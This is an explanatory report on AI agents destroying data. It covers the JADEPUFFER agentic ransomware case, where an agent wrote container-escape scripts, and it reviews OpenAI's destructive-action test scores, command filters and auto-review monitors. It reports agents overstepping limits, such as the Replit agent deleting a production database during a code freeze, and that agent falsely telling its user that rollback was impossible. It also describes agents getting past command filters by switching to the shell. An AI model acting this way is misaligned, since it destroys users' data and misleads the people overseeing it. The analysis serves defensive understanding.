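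Clark argues that the more than 600 separate payloads make that even less likely. His argument depends on the payloads differing from each other and suiting what came before, and outsiders have seen only a selection of them. The number alone proves little, because simple scanning programs send thousands of requests and Clark doesn't say how long the "compressed window" in which the agent ran the payloads was.

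The target also presented planted text in ordinary language, and the attacker reacted in a way that made sense only if something had understood it. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. A conventional script would have ignored the text, so this is potentially the best evidence, but readers can't check it because Clark reveals neither the text nor the reaction.

He also lists the Bitcoin address, a well-known example from developers' documentation. A model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over 737 transactions, so the attacker may have supplied it. Clark says he can't tell which is true, so the address doesn't count for or against autonomy. The Decoder was less careful and called the training data the likely source.

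The evidence makes it likely that a model chose and wrote the individual steps without waiting for a person, but it does not show that the model chose the goal. Clark said that a human set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chose the victim, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. Sysdig never saw the instructions the agent received, so nobody outside the operation knows how detailed they were. CyberScoop also reports evidence that several models took part, but the only detail it gives is that the agent stole keys for four AI providers, which does not show that the agent ran on those providers' models.

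### The password, the decoy and the missing second source

The largest gap in the story is how the agent got the database password. Clark did not see the agent find it on any of the victim's systems and describes its origin as unknown. CyberScoop inferred from this that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, states as fact that someone obtained the password in an earlier break-in and gave it to the operation. That may well be true, but Sysdig's published evidence doesn't establish it. The password's origin matters because getting into the database is often the hardest part of such an attack, and this agent may have been given that access.

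The Langflow server may have been a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that security researchers put on the internet to record what attackers do. Clark never calls it one, but he writes that a file the agent saved there ended up "inside the jail" (a closed environment that keeps a program away from the real system) and became "a captured artifact". The planted text would also fit a honeypot. When the attacker returned to the server in July, after Sysdig had published its report, the same flaw was still open. The owner of a real server would presumably have fixed it by then. This evidence is circumstantial, and Sysdig has not confirmed that the server was a honeypot.

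If the server was a decoy, the recording of the agent's behaviour is probably unusually complete, which strengthens the case for autonomy, but the break-in would be weak evidence of how well real organisations defend themselves. The damage to the database would have to be assessed separately. Clark describes the database as a production system, but his evidence about it comes from material captured on the Langflow server. The figure of 1,342 encrypted items appears in the agent's own ransom note. Clark reports no examination of the damaged database and no statement from its owner, whom Sysdig has not named.

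In early July, The Decoder noted that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks of this kind. Other companies have since written about the case, but they have mostly repeated Sysdig's findings. WatchGuard acknowledges in its *Ransomware* entry on JADEPUFFER that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research. No independent confirmation appears to have followed in the autumn.

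### ENCFORGE and the return in July

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the attacker's second visit on 20 July. This time the agent was supposed to use a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including many that hold AI models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search. Clark links this visit to the June attack mainly through the email address in the ransom note. An imitator could have copied the address from his first report, but would gain nothing by directing victims to someone else's mailbox.

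ENCFORGE corrects the mistake with the key. It creates a new key for each run and encrypts that key with a second, public key stored in the program. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the attacker can keep that one on his own computer. A victim who paid could therefore, in principle, get the data back. The program cannot send files anywhere, so the attacker's only leverage is the encryption. It also contains code for deleting Windows's built-in restore copies.

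The agent's attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, apparently because the agent requested a slightly different file name from the one on the attacker's server. The agent was also working inside a container, an isolated environment meant to keep programs away from the underlying machine. In about five and a half minutes, it wrote a series of scripts to escape the container, each correcting a fault in the previous one. The last script was meant to copy ENCFORGE out of the container, start it and count the encrypted files. But it was supposed to copy the program from the location where the download had failed, so it is doubtful that ENCFORGE encrypted anything on that server. If the server was a decoy, it also held no valuable data.

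An organisation can restore a trained AI model from a backup, because a model is stored in files and an intact copy works as well as the original. Clark argues that an organisation can't simply restore a model and that rebuilding one costs between $75,000 and $500,000, but this is true only without a backup. He later concedes that a backup returns the organisation to an earlier state, after which it has to repeat the training done since. The recovery point matters more for AI models than for most office documents because a week of lost training can be very expensive.

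### Attacks in which people and agents shared the work

In two other 2026 cases, ransomware groups appear to have given an agent part of the work. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports on an investigation by the security company Sophos into the group Aur0ra. Its members gave agents in the coding tool Cursor a login to a victim's network and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little supervision. One instruction was to find the victim's backup servers. In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages all user accounts, and the group later listed three of those victims on its website for leaking stolen data. People still carried out the initial break-in and released the ransomware.

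Aur0ra is better corroborated than JADEPUFFER, though less than the number of reports suggests. The companies Gambit Security and CloudSEK also published analyses, but both seem to have used the same folder of files that the group had left exposed on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, Gambit counted 10 victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026 and found that the agent did not always achieve what the operators wanted. OODA Loop reports that Reuters put the number of companies breached at seven or more.

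In September 2026, a member of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of schools in the United Kingdom. The attack lasted from 10 to 19 September and encrypted 37 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*. It began with the theft of passwords stored in the schools' backup system.

In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published on 3 November for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu concludes that a person and a model probably divided the work. When a command failed, the next attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was one word or a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. Baciu suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. His evidence for a model is weaker than Sysdig's, because gaps of that length leave enough time for someone to copy an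 error message into a chatbot and paste back the answer. He says he can't rule this out, and he doesn't know which model it was. The attackers did encrypt data, but they used the group's usual program to do it.

A group called n0n claimed in November 2026 that its agents had attacked two credit card companies and a large bank, and it lists 365 victims within three months. National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* describes data theft but no encryption or destruction. The bank denied being attacked and blamed its outage that week on a software bug. Extortionists have good reason to exaggerate, so the group's own victim list is poor evidence.

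Surveys can make such attacks look far more common than investigated cases do. In a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said that the attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure would count any use of AI, such as writing an email or a script with a chatbot, and victims usually can't tell whether a criminal did that. Sophos staff marked 86 customer cases as involving AI in the 12 months to 29 June 2026, but a closer review confirmed only 34 as hostile activity with AI, and not all of those involved agents. Neither the poll nor Sophos's count, which covers only its own customers, shows what share of ransomware attacks agents carry out.

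### Less skill, or just more speed?

Clark concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". An attacker who runs the agent on a stolen AI account pays almost nothing. JADEPUFFER's agent broke in, searched for passwords, took over a second server and destroyed the data on it, without its operator needing to know how any of these steps work. The British ransomware seller in Anthropic's report also fits this view, since he apparently could not have built his product alone.

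JADEPUFFER is better evidence that AI agents make destruction easy than that they make extortion easy. An extortionist has to keep the key, receive the money and convince victims that paying will get their data back. In June, the attacker had no key and possibly no access to the wallet named in the ransom note. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel saw a distinctly unskilled person behind the model. (She wrongly says in her summary that there was no Bitcoin address.) Walton's observation partly supports Clark, because it means that somebody with little skill could destroy a database. It also suggests that an agent does not by itself provide the competence to run a criminal business. ENCFORGE handles keys properly, which may be a sign that the operator was learning.

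Other specialists think that agents mainly speed up attacks on neglected systems. The Langflow flaw had been public for over a year, one of the Nacos flaws dated from 2021, and the database accepted logins to its most powerful account from anywhere on the internet. Shane Barney, head of security at the password company Keeper, called the case a failure of credential management at machine speed, according to The Decoder. In ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam calls it a reminder to install updates, because AI makes known flaws faster to exploit.

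The size of the speedup is uncertain. In the same article, Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, claims that defenders now have seconds instead of hours between the first warning and serious damage. The 31-second figure does not support this, because it measures the time taken to fix one failed login. A single round of tests on the database server took about eight minutes, and the attack on the schools lasted nine days. Sophos is more moderate in its work on Aur0ra, arguing that updates, stronger logins and monitoring still work if someone responds quickly.

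Nobody has compared agents with human attackers on the same systems, so the effects of lower skill and higher speed can't be separated. Automated extortion is older than agents. Clark mentions earlier campaigns in which criminals held MySQL databases to ransom and reused the same contact addresses across thousands of victims. Simple scripts were enough for those attacks because exposed databases are much alike. Moving from one server to another deeper in a network is harder to script because every network has its own layout and errors. A skilled person can do it but has to choose which victims are worth the time, and a small organisation with a forgotten server may not have been worth it before.

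## Can training and instructions keep an agent from destroying data?

The criminal behind JADEPUFFER used an agent to attack other people's servers, while William Baude only wanted correct page numbers. A developer has to prepare a model to refuse users like the first and to help users like the second without damaging anything. Training has made models better at both, but a good result at one is weak evidence of a good result at the other.

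### Refusing a criminal and avoiding an accident

Developers often publish a *system card* that describes a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports separate scores for refusing malicious requests and for avoiding destructive actions during ordinary programming. OpenAI generated artificial requests, code and computer set-ups related to malicious software, and trained the model to refuse the dangerous requests but still help with legitimate work that uses similar techniques. The model refused every malicious request in a set of test cases compiled by OpenAI's policy experts. It scored 0.75 out of 1 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for the older GPT-5-Codex, which had also refused every malicious request.

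The results can differ so much because a refusal depends mostly on the content of the request. Someone who asks for a program that encrypts a stranger's files and displays a ransom demand has stated the purpose. Asking an agent to clean up a folder is innocent, but whether a deletion does harm depends on what is in the folder, who put it there and whether another copy exists. The agent has to find this out during the task and then choose a command that does only what it should. A model could therefore recognise every request for ransomware and still delete its user's thesis. Being very careful with the user's files also might not stop a model from writing a wiper, because writing the program changes none of the user's data.

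OpenAI lists deleting all files on a computer as a possible result of prompt injection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ignored all the planted instructions in OpenAI's test, but neither of the two example attacks OpenAI gives would destroy data. One tries to make the agent stop its task early, and the other tries to make it give a fixed word as its final answer. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle an instruction to delete files.

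### Training a model to leave other people's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is rewriting a price list while its user corrects a price in the same file. If the agent finds the change, treats it as a fault because it didn't make it, and restores an earlier version of the file, the user loses the correction.

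OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward that makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received a reward if it didn't revert those edits.

This method trains an agent to respect changes made by someone else, which is only part of the problem. An agent can empty a drive through a quoting error without deciding to revert anyone's work. OpenAI's description of the risk also mentions vague requests, such as an instruction to clean a folder, but its published scores don't show separately how the models handle them.

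### What the scores measure

The table gives the avoidance scores OpenAI has reported for several generations of models, where higher is better. The first four scores come from *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the rest come from the system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Model | Date of the card | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | December 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | December 2025 | 0.70 |
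| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | 0.83, 0.81 and 0.73 |

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and compared its models only with each other. The tests also don't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had added instructions to its command-line harness telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Such instructions may account for part of the rise from 0.76 to 0.88. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company tested earlier models with extra cautionary prompting but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it, so some of the drop to 0.83 may come from removing the prompting. The same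 card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88 instead of 0.90, perhaps because OpenAI re-tests the most recent versions of older models.

The cards omit the number of test tasks used for each score, so it's hard to tell a real change from chance. With 100 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 would be about five percentage points, as large as the difference. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 1.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

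In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the rise to 88% but pointed out that the model still failed to avoid destruction in the other 12%. The test deliberately puts a user's changes in the agent's way, and most real tasks probably involve no such conflict, so the result doesn't mean that the agent destroys something in 12% of everyday tasks.

An agent can also avoid all damage by doing nothing, so the GPT-5.6 card adds a combined score that requires the agent to complete a difficult task correctly and leave the user's data intact. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If Sol's combined score and its score for preserving data are shares of the same tasks, it overwrote something in 17% of them, preserved everything but failed the task in 39%, and completed the task with the data intact in 44%.

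### A harder test of undoing changes

Undoing work is especially risky because the agent has to know which changes are its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a test in which the agent, at the end of a long session, has to reverse everything it did and leave the user's work alone. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the next model's results on this test.

| Model | Agent reversed all of its own changes | Agent left the user's work intact |
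|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the ordinary test but preserved the user's work in only 8% of these sessions. Leaving a user's edits alone seems to be a different skill from picking out the agent's own changes hours later. OpenAI then trained its models specifically for this situation, and the scores rose sharply. This is good evidence that training works, but also that it may not carry over to situations it didn't cover. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases, though OpenAI chose these sessions to be difficult. The GPT-5.6 card's section on destructive actions omits this test.

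OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 tended to go beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low. In July 2026, some users reported losing data this way. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, and another user's screenshot showed the agent's statement that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which cleared database tables. Shumer had let the agent run in full-access mode, directly on his computer. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records the reports as a harmful incident. The reports fit OpenAI's finding, but they are too few to show whether GPT-5.6 destroyed data more often than GPT-5.5.

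OpenAI claims that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. The claim covers unauthorised transactions and excessive access as well as data loss, so it can't be converted into an avoidance score. Besides training the model, OpenAI runs a monitoring system that looks for destructive changes nobody requested and can pause or stop the agent, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

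### Why written rules fail

Developers and users can also tell an agent in writing what not to do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a good example, which lets the agent edit files and run tests freely but requires it to ask before deleting files or removing database tables. If something blocks its progress, the agent should look for the cause instead of deleting the obstacle. It should also investigate unfamiliar files before removing them, because they may be the user's unfinished work.

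An agent that always followed these rules would avoid many losses. But the harness only adds them to the text that the model receives, where they change how likely each response is. The agent can still run a command that the rules forbid, whereas withdrawing its access to a folder would stop it from deleting the files there.

In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's input; ten reports fall in both groups. When one user asked about an ignored rule, the agent replied that it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules, though such a reply doesn't establish the cause.

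Better training can make agents ignore instructions less often, although progress isn't steady. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking by replaying parts of its staff's coding sessions with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 more often ignored users' limits on code changes, treated existing work as its own, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all the problems were mild. The second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and the highest didn't occur.

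OpenAI also trains its models to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on a test of this, with 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for confirmations in general, but the test has no separate category for deleting data.

An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches this limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Suppose a user begins by telling the agent never to touch the archive folder. Six hours later, the summary details the program's remaining faults but omits the rule about the archive. Even a model that follows every instruction it receives can't follow this one, because the rule is no longer in the text sent to it. Zhong and colleagues therefore conclude that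 a better model alone can't solve the problem.

A better model may write better summaries, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a single task through repeated compaction. But even if each summary has a 95% chance of retaining a particular rule, the rule has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. The harness can avoid this loss by storing the rules separately and adding them back to the model's input after every compaction, though the model could still ignore them.

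Rules also work only if the agent recognises that they apply. An agent that has to ask before deleting a user's documents won't ask if it mistakes them for temporary files. In the quoting error that emptied a Cursor user's C: drive, the agent's description of the command mentioned only an empty folder, so the agent would have had no reason to apply a rule against deleting the user's data.

A user's request can push an agent towards deleting data. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines harmless requests that lead agents operating a computer to do serious damage. In 100 of its cases (22.9%), a request for a clean or minimal result led to destructive deletions or resets, as the agents put tidiness ahead of keeping the data. Some of these requests asked for only the final file to remain or for the agent to finish everything in one go. The percentage is a share of the cases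 studied and doesn't measure how often a request to tidy up ends badly.

### The Replit database

The best-known failure of a written rule happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent on the coding platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that nothing in the live system was to change. According to Fortune, the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

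When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and had destroyed months of work in seconds. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. He later said he should have challenged the claim.

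The agent's false claim that the data was lost could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore, or kept working in a way that made recovery harder. Whether an agent says that data is lost or that everything is fine, its statement is a reason to check the backups and the platform's recovery tools.

The deletion is better documented than most because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished program could no longer reach production data. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The freeze had not removed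 the agent's access to the production database, and stronger wording would not have removed it either.

### A small risk over many tasks

An agent that rarely makes destructive errors can still make one if people use it often enough. If the probability of such an error in one task is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if the probability is 0.1% per task, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep that risk below 1%, the agent could make a destructive error in only about one task in 100,000.

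The 0.1% rate is an assumption. The avoidance scores can't replace it because OpenAI's test creates conflicts on purpose, but they can help show how such a rate might arise. If a user's changes get in the agent's way in one of every 200 real tasks, which is a guess, and the agent then overwrites them 17% of the time, as Sol apparently did in the test, it would overwrite a user's changes in 0.085% of tasks.

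Errors tend to cluster, so tasks are not independent. A quoting error may occur only with a certain shell and a certain kind of folder name, but it can recur whenever those conditions are present. Suppose the agent destroys data in 1% of tasks for one user in ten and never does so for the others. The average is still 0.1% per task. After 1,000 tasks each, nearly everyone in the affected tenth has lost data and nobody else has. That is about 10% of users, rather than the 63% expected if tasks were independent and every user faced the average risk. A user with a long clean record may be in the unaffected group, but the next update or the first request to tidy a folder could change that.

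The formula also counts every error equally, whether it deletes a temporary file or a company's customer records. It assumes nobody changes anything after the first loss, although most people would probably restrict the agent or at least make a backup.

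## Why does blocking a command not block its effect?

The easiest restriction to add is a *command filter*, a set of rules in the harness that compares each command with stored patterns before it runs. Written instructions only influence the model, but a filter can stop a command whatever the model does. However, the filter checks only the text of a command, so it can miss commands that damage the data the user wants to protect.

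### How a command filter works

When the model submits a shell command, the harness checks the command's text against its rules one by one. A rule may match any command that begins with certain words, or it may use a pattern with wildcards that match any text. Depending on the rule, the harness runs the command, refuses it, or asks the user. A typical set of rules might allow commands that only list files, block commands that format a disk, and require the user's approval before a folder is deleted.

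Harnesses need such rules because they can't control shell commands as closely as their own tools. A built-in tool for editing files is part of the harness, so the harness can check which file the tool is about to change and block the edit if the file is off limits. A shell command starts another program, and the harness doesn't control what that program does next. This is why the Cursor user lost his D: drive even though he had turned on two file-protection settings.

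### The same text can have different effects

A command's effect depends on both its text and the state of the machine when it runs. That state includes the files and folders, the contents of any scripts, the folder the agent is working in, and the installed programs. The filter sees only the text, so in general it can't refuse exactly the commands that would have harmful effects.

The same command can be harmless in one system state and destroy data in another. A filter that reads only the command's text makes the same decision in both states, however its rules are written. If it allows the command, it permits the damage in the second state, and if it refuses, it blocks useful work in the first. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program from its source code with a standard command. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's outside packages, the same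 command also reads the user's login key and changes their shell settings.

Conversely, two different commands, *c*₁ and *c*₂, can have the same effect, so that E(*c*₁, *s*) = E(*c*₂, *s*). A rule that blocks only *c*₁ still allows *c*₂. A developer can't list every command to forbid, because any command can be extended indefinitely with steps that don't change its effect. Broad patterns catch many of these variations, but agents routinely write and run small programs, and every general-purpose programming language can delete files.

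An agent can get past a filter without hostile intent, just by trying another command when one fails. In several reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool deleted it through the shell.

A developer can instead allow only a list of approved commands. This blocks unlisted substitutes, but an approved command can still have different effects depending on the state of the system. The list also has to include the commands the agent needs to do its job. A programming agent needs to run the project's own code, so its list has to permit whatever that code does.

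### Rice's theorem

A more thorough filter could account for the state by opening every script a command would run and examining the files it would touch. This would prevent many errors, but even a filter with complete information about *c* and *s* could not be perfect.

The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem strictly covers only the output a program computes from its input, but the same reasoning applies to deleting a file.

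No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a certain thesis. For any program P that only performs a calculation, we can write a program Q that runs P and then deletes the thesis. Q deletes the thesis exactly when P finishes, so a checker that was always right about Q would also let us determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

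For example, P could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To predict whether Q deletes the thesis, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists.

Any filter that always reaches a decision must therefore allow some harmful programs or refuse some harmless ones. It can block every harmful program by refusing any program it can't prove safe, but it will then refuse some useful work too. The theorem doesn't show how often either error happens, and a good filter might be right about nearly every command agents run in practice. Turing's and Rice's results also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could trace them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, which is too many to trace in practice.

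None of this prevents a system from checking each operation as it occurs. When Q gets as far as deleting the thesis, it has to ask the operating system to do so, and the system can refuse that request without having predicted anything. If P never finishes, the request never comes. (The next section covers restrictions on files and operations.)

### The case of the 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he had asked the agent for 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. He told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder, called a "mirror", and rebuild it.

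The old test folder contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows entries that look like folders but redirect programs to other folders on the same computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files. The agent wrote its own Python clean-up script, which followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. The script deleted 55,550 files in all, at about 540 per second, and about 87% of them were live.

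According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz, the script included a precaution against following symbolic links, which redirect programs to another location, as junctions do. Windows treats junctions as a different type of object, so a test for symbolic links can miss them. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* gives a slightly different explanation, in which the precaution covered the linked folders but not the folders nested below them.

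Holmquist (2015) reported in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions* that a standard Python function for going through a folder and its subfolders entered junctions even when the programmer had told it not to follow links. Windows creates some junctions in every user's home folder, so a program can come across them even if the machine's owner has never made one. Machalow (2022) later contributed a separate test for junctions to Python in *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*. No published account establishes that the agent's script used the function Holmquist described, but his report shows how a programmer could take the obvious precaution and still delete the wrong files.

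In the notation above, *c* is the command that ran the clean-up script on the test folder. If the folder had contained only ordinary files, the command would have deleted 7,332 files, as intended, but with the 614 junctions in place it deleted 55,550. The command's text is the same in both cases, and it names the folder that the agent was supposed to clear. A filter that also read the script would have found a precaution against following links, which would have made the command look even safer. Preventing the loss required checking where each file was stored just before deleting it.

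The deletion also erased the stored file contents and history in the project's Git repository, which was on the same computer. The index, a list of 7,221 file paths, survived, so Git could list the missing files but not restore them.

All of this comes from one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's account includes no comment from Anthropic. The figures are at least consistent with each other, and the mechanism is known.

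A command can also hide the target of a deletion by showing only a variable, a name that stands for a stored value such as a folder's path. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test of a script meant to clean up after agents. The script correctly recognised the developer's home folder as dangerous to delete. But the test's final clean-up step reused the variable that still held the folder's path, and so deleted the folder. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, stopped the process too late but recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

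### How often filters fail in the reports

Zhong and colleagues found that the harness contributed to the problem in 218 of their 290 reports, and the model in 168. Many reports have both causes because the researchers also count a harness as a cause when it fails to stop the model's mistake. The higher count therefore doesn't show that harnesses are less reliable than models.

In 77 reports, an agent used the shell to do something that the rules for built-in tools would have prevented or could not cover. Another category, with 52 reports, involves filters that checked a command's text but not its effect. Some blocked one command but allowed another that did the same thing. Others approved a command because of the program it named, although the rest of the line made that program write files or run other code. If a line contains several commands, a filter that checks only the beginning may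 approve them all because the first is allowed.

Hardly anyone reports a deletion that a filter stopped, so these counts can't show what share of dangerous commands a filter misses.

Developers have put considerable work into their filters. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six harnesses.

| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public |
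| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 |
| Cursor | None | – |

The number of rules doesn't reliably measure protection. Ten rules that flag every unfamiliar command could stop more damage than a hundred that each forbid a particular one. Cursor has no default rules for shell commands, and its users can add only rules that allow a command. However, it runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, with a fallback for commands that fail there. Copilot's filter uses about 46 lines of code for every rule, which suggests how hard it is to interpret commands from their text.

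### Asking the user

Many harnesses prompt the user to approve or reject doubtful commands. The user has information that a filter lacks, such as which folder contains the only copy of a thesis. But the prompt usually shows only the command, so the user has to predict its effect, E(*c*, *s*), from the same text that the filter checks. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 reports partly to prompts that didn't give users enough information. One such prompt requested permission to run a project's set-up script. The command was short and routine, but approving it authorised everything in the script.

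The developer with the 614 junctions would probably have approved the clean-up, since he had asked the agent to rebuild the test folder. He would have refused only if he had remembered the junctions and suspected that the script would follow them.

In 80 reports, the harness ran the action without asking because approval was automatic, for example when the user had turned on YOLO mode. The researchers explain this as a response to fatigue, since a session can produce hundreds of prompts.

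As a compromise, some harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex, let users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (*Running Codex safely*). In an example that Zhong and colleagues recorded, a user wanted to replace one word in one file, and Codex offered to stop asking about the text-editing command it was going to use. A user who accepts in effect adds a rule to the filter based on a single example, even though a command of the same kind may ruin the next file.

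Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts users' approval rate in Claude Code at 97% and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to test Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. According to the blog Hyrax, only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, so they may have been less careful. But they were reviewing single commands for a limited time, while some users do it all day.

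Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts. This is plausible, but people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

### Replacing the user with another model

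Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a model that reviews actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow an action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic sells the product it tested, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to attribute to small flaws in the experiment's design.

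Other tests give a less favourable result. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's own figures for an earlier evaluation of auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, meaning those that went beyond what the user wanted. The newsletter calls the missed actions dangerous, but an agent can exceed its instructions without doing serious harm.

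*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. With this reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in its manual mode. The reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives, an even higher share than Claude Code users approve. This is another reason not to take a high approval rate as proof of inattention.

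A reviewing model can consider more than a simple filter can, such as the user's request and the results of earlier commands. If *k* stands for this extra information, the decision becomes F(*c*, *k*). The decision is still the same whenever two states of the machine have the same *c* and *k*, even if they lead to different effects. In the test folder case, *k* would have needed to include the junctions and their targets. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment, and recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

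### What filters are good for

Filters are still worth having. Checking a command against a hundred patterns takes a tiny fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, while a reviewing model adds some delay and expense to each action. A filter needs no special permissions on the computer and works the same way on any operating system. It can also let harmless commands through automatically, so the user has fewer prompts to read.

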